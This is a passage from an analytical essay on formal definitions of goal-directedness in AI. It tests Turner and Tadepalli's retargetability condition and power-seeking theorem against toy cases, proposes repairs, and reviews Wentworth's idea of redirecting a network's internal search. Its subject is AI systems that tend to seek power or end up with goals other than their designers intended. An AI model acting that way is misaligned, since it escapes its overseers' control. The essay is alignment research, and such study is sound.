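A lookup table that lists a planner's choice for every utility function has the same *f* as the planner, so it has the formal property whenever the planner does. The table needs six rows to cover the six arrangements of 10, 5 and 0 at Pac-Man's fork. With 20 outcomes, a single orbit could need more than two quintillion rows. The size of such tables is a good practical reason to expect a system that handles many targets to compute its choices more compactly. But that is a limit on what people can build, and the definition does not distinguish the table from the planner.

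A system that handles many targets well must know a lot about its environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) considers agents that take a goal as input, and assumes a limit on how far they fall short of the best possible performance over a large set of simple goals. Any such agent's policy contains an accurate predictive model of its environment, which an observer can recover by giving the agent different goals and watching what it does. For example, suppose a competent agent can get a cherry either from an unreliable machine or by winning a bet with known odds. If an observer varies the odds, the point at which the agent switches reveals its implicit estimate of the machine's reliability.

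*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partially observed environments and stochastic agents. It also shows that less general agents contain enough information to recover a world model, using goals with only two different subgoals.

A large enough lookup table would also contain a world model in this sense, because the result concerns information that someone could extract from the choices. So pursuing many targets competently requires knowledge of the environment, but not necessarily search.

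*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that neither behaviour nor internal mechanism gives an objective measure of whether a system pursues goals, and that a measurement can show only how well some formal model fits the system. If so, there may be no objective answer to whether the planner has a goal that the table lacks. The two still differ in practice, because an engineer can improve the planner's route-finding once for all targets but would have to correct the table row by row.

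The utility minimizer is easier to classify. It has the formal property, and it also meets the informal requirements if its operator knows that it picks the option with the lowest utility. To send it to the cherry, the operator gives the cherry the lowest utility. This resembles the sign flip in Flint's ball-guiding robot. A parameter can therefore work as a target even when high numbers mark what the procedure avoids.

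Each of these checks concerns a single choice situation. Suppose the ghost moves from the left branch of the fork to the right, and the fruits move to the left. A planner that uses the current board changes its route. A lookup table of turns written for the old board still turns right when the cherry has the highest utility, so Pac-Man runs into the ghost. Both procedures had the formal property at the original fork. Much of the usefulness of Flint's vase robot comes from coping with changes like this. We have to apply the definition again in new surroundings to learn whether a procedure is retargetable there.

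### The definition as a sufficient condition

Turner and Tadepalli present retargetability as "a sufficient condition for power-seeking tendencies", not as an analysis of search. On this reading, none of the three examples counts against the theorem. The conclusion about majorities is true of both the random chooser and the lock. The delivery robot shows only that the condition isn't necessary, and nobody claimed that it was.

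However, Turner and Tadepalli also rely on the informal meaning. They write that people could direct useful general AI agents to do a range of tasks, and that this flexibility can give the agents power-seeking tendencies. Their argument works only if flexible systems usually have the formal property, and the delivery robot is flexible without having it.

They also list non-retargetable decision-making among the situations where their results are "not concerning or not applicable". The theorem doesn't apply to the delivery robot, but the robot still leaves its charger in about two-thirds of random draws. So a developer can't show that a system tends to stay where it is just by showing that it lacks the property.

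### Three repairs

A repair can either add a requirement to *n*-retargetability or replace it. If a requirement is added, the theorem still holds, because every procedure that meets the stricter definition also meets the original one. An added requirement can exclude the random chooser, but it cannot include the delivery robot. A replacement that includes the robot cannot imply the theorem's conclusion as it stands, because that conclusion covers every orbit and is false for the robot in the orbit of (0.9, 0.5, 0).

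The mildest repair is to require that the procedure depend on its parameter. For example, the definition could require at least one setting that favours *A*, which the random chooser doesn't have. Requiring such a setting in every orbit would be too strict, because the satisficer with a threshold of 3 never favours death in the orbit of (10, 5, 0), though it does at (10, 0, 0). The lock and the numbered rule both meet the milder requirement, so this repair removes only the emptiest cases, such as the random chooser. Dependence on the parameter also cannot replace retargetability, since a rule that picks death with probability 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the utilities, still favours death at every setting.

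Full steerability is a stronger condition. For each available outcome, some setting must produce it. The rule that never picks the cherry fails this condition, but the lock still satisfies it, because the right code opens it and any other code keeps it shut, and those are its only two outcomes.

On its own, full steerability implies little about what a procedure does under most parameter settings. Suppose the delivery robot's utilities lie between 0 and 10, and it stays on its charger unless a job beats staying by more than 9. Its owner can still send it to either job by giving that job 10 and everything else 0. But the robot stays on its charger in four of the six ways to assign 10, 5 and 0 to staying and the two jobs, and in about 99% of random draws of the utilities.

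Competence for every target is the most useful replacement. Suppose each outcome is available with certainty, and whenever one outcome has strictly the highest utility, the procedure brings it about with probability above one half. A setting then favours *A* exactly when the best outcome is in *A*. Within an orbit, each outcome has the highest utility equally often. If *A* has *a* outcomes and *B* has *b*, the settings that favour *B* therefore outnumber those that favour *A* by exactly *b* to *a*, which is two to one at Pac-Man's fork.

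So the theorem's conclusion holds for competent procedures at every setting with a single best outcome, whether they search, consult a table or do something else. Competence supports Turner and Tadepalli's argument from usefulness better than full steerability does, because people usually want a system that reliably does what they ask, not just one that can produce each outcome under some setting.

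The threshold of one half matters. A robot might do whatever job its owner wants 40% of the time and otherwise get stuck and return to its charger. It would be equally good at every job, but it would favour *A* at every setting. The assumption that outcomes are certain also matters, because when the options mixed good and bad fruits, even a perfect maximizer chose death more than half the time.

The table below applies the definition and the three repairs to the test cases. In this version, the numbered rule picks death at 1 and the apple at every other number, and the delivery robot has the original margin of 1 point.

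| Procedure | *n*-retargetable | Depends on parameter | Fully steerable | Competent for every target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random chooser | yes | no | no | no |
| Numbered rule | yes | yes | no | no |
| Delivery robot | no | yes | yes | only if the target leads by more than 1 |
| Lookup table copying a maximizer | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Utility minimizer | yes | yes | yes | yes, if the lowest utility marks the target |

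The entry for the delivery robot is more informative than a plain failure because it identifies the settings at which the robot goes where its owner points it. The two-to-one majority holds in every orbit of those settings. No entry distinguishes the table from a planner, so none of these repairs is enough for someone who requires the procedure to search.

### Agents that respond to consequences

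Retargetability concerns what happens when the target changes and the environment stays the same. Kenton and colleagues also consider changes to the environment, and propose that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. By their definition, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

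The main example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. It moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Going right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time, and going left gets it 30% of the time. If the cheese is usually on the left instead, or the mouse usually slips, going left becomes better, and a mouse that knows about the change goes left.

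Kenton and colleagues use a further test to distinguish the mouse's goal from its means. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to changes in the ice. It would still adapt to changes in the cheese if it could influence whether it got any. By this test, the cheese is the goal and the position is a means.

This approach again distinguishes the ball from the robot. Suppose someone bends the far end of the steepest ramp upward, so that it no longer leads to the lowest point. The ball still sets off down that ramp because it responds to the slope beneath it, not to where the ramp leads. A planner aiming for the lowest point would take another ramp. The random chooser and the lock don't adapt to consequences either, but the delivery robot does.

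The lookup table is a borderline case, much like a thermostat. If someone changes a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat doesn't adapt, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process does count. Kenton and colleagues treat trained policies the same way. A frozen policy usually isn't an agent, but the process that trains it is. Turner and Tadepalli likewise apply retargetability to training. A lookup table would qualify together with a person who rewrites it whenever the board changes.

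A procedure can adapt to consequences without producing a majority for *B*. The delivery robot with a margin of 9 adapts when a job becomes valuable enough, but it stays on its charger at most settings. Kenton and colleagues prove that their method identifies agents correctly if, among other assumptions, every agent responds optimally in every situation. Under that assumption, *B* again has a majority for choices among certain outcomes, but only because every agent is then a maximizer, and Turner and Tadepalli developed their theorem to avoid assuming optimality. Under weaker assumptions, Kenton and colleagues' method still finds the decisions but may also label other things as decisions.

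The method's results also depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the model leaves out what an agent ultimately wants but includes the things that directly cause it, the method labels those causes as the agent's goals.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no answer with a score. The score measures how much better you can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given utility function, with whatever degree of competence fits best, than by assuming that it acts at random. A mouse that chooses between two directions at random scores 0. One that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2.

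This gives the delivery robot partial credit when it ignores a slightly better job. Suppose staying is worth 9.5 and the two jobs are worth 10 and 0. The robot stays and scores 0.30, out of a maximum of 1.10 for a choice among three options. The score is positive because the hypothesis that the robot pursues these utilities imperfectly still predicts its choice better than chance.

A system that reliably gets the worst outcome receives the same score as one that reliably gets the best. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because neither result is likely to be an accident, and mention that one could give a negative score to systems that do worse than random. The power-seeking theorem depends on that sign. Suppose a rule picks death whenever death is the best or worst of the three outcomes, and otherwise picks the best fruit. It always takes the best or worst option, so it gets the full score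 at all six arrangements of 10, 5 and 0, yet it chooses death in four of them. If we require the full score with a positive sign at every setting, the rule must always take the best option, so it chooses a fruit in four arrangements and death in two.

None of these proposals has settled what a goal is. *Math for AI safety* still treats a precise mathematical definition of an AI system's goals and beliefs as an open problem. In the meantime, it suggests measuring a system's *time horizon*, the highest task difficulty at which the system succeeds about half the time. Time horizon measures competence but doesn't identify a target that anyone could change.

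### Redirecting a search inside a network

Whether a system contains an actual search matters most to people who want to edit one. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes redirecting trained networks from the inside. The method relies on interpretability tools, which let researchers work out what a network's internal activity represents, and it has three steps:

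1. Find the network's own concept for a suitable target, such as what its user intends.
2. Find the part of the network that searches for ways to reach a target.
3. Rewire that part so that it aims at the chosen concept.

If this worked, it would remove the *inner alignment problem*, the danger that training gives a system a different goal from the one its designers trained it for. Someone would still have to choose the right target. Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. Engineers might also have to redirect the search repeatedly during training, starting when it was only partly formed.

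The formal property doesn't help much with retargeting a network's search, because an engineer who knows only that the network is *n*-retargetable from *A* to *B* doesn't know where it stores its target or what to write there. Wentworth's idea of general-purpose search is closer to competence for every target. Such a search takes any goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that scores well on that goal.

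Wentworth expects training to produce such processes because they are useful for solving parts of a problem. A route planner searching for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can first search for one to Sacramento, using the same process with a different destination. This reuse is possible only if the process accepts new targets. Wentworth also argues that training favours compact solutions, and that one general search can take up less of a network than a separate routine for every goal.

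Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, doubted that the systems people care about would contain such a search. Shah considered the idea a very specific claim about how intelligence works, supported only by weak arguments. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the work would be coming up with those plans, and changing the target used to compare them might not help much.

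Suppose a network generates ten plans independently, each with a 1% chance of leading to *B*, and then picks the plan that is best for its target. The chance that at least one plan leads to *B* is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, so even with a perfect picking step, the network can choose from *B* in at most about 10% of cases, whatever its target is. Changing the target redirects the picking step, but the network as a whole favours *A* at every setting, so it is not retargetable from *A* to *B*. With a million such plans, this limit practically disappears.

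Wentworth replied that efficient search doesn't mean generating whole plans and comparing them. In a maze, for example, a search can ignore the walls and first explore directions that reduce the straight-line distance to the exit. The same shortcut works for other destinations in the maze. Another commenter gave a less favourable example, the chess program Stockfish. Many of its shortcuts estimate whether a move helps to win, so they would be of little use for maximizing the number of pawns it ever had, and its stored endgame solutions would be useless.

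The disagreement narrowed when Wentworth explained that only the outermost search needs a new target. The smaller searches inside it would keep receiving whatever targets helped solve the main problem. Shah accepted that a trained network could plausibly work this way, and saw no strong reason the method would fail on one that did. But Shah still expected systems to be more closely tuned to their training tasks and to rely less on search, and so expected trouble retargeting an adult human, even with tools for reading and editing the brain. Wentworth thought this would basically work, although the result would be quite different from a normal human. People can take on many kinds of jobs but mostly act on habit, whereas someone with a fixed target would pursue it single-mindedly.

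The power-seeking theorem could apply even if Shah is right. A network that runs mostly on learned habits may contain no search for an engineer to redirect, but the process that trained it could still be retargetable in the formal sense.
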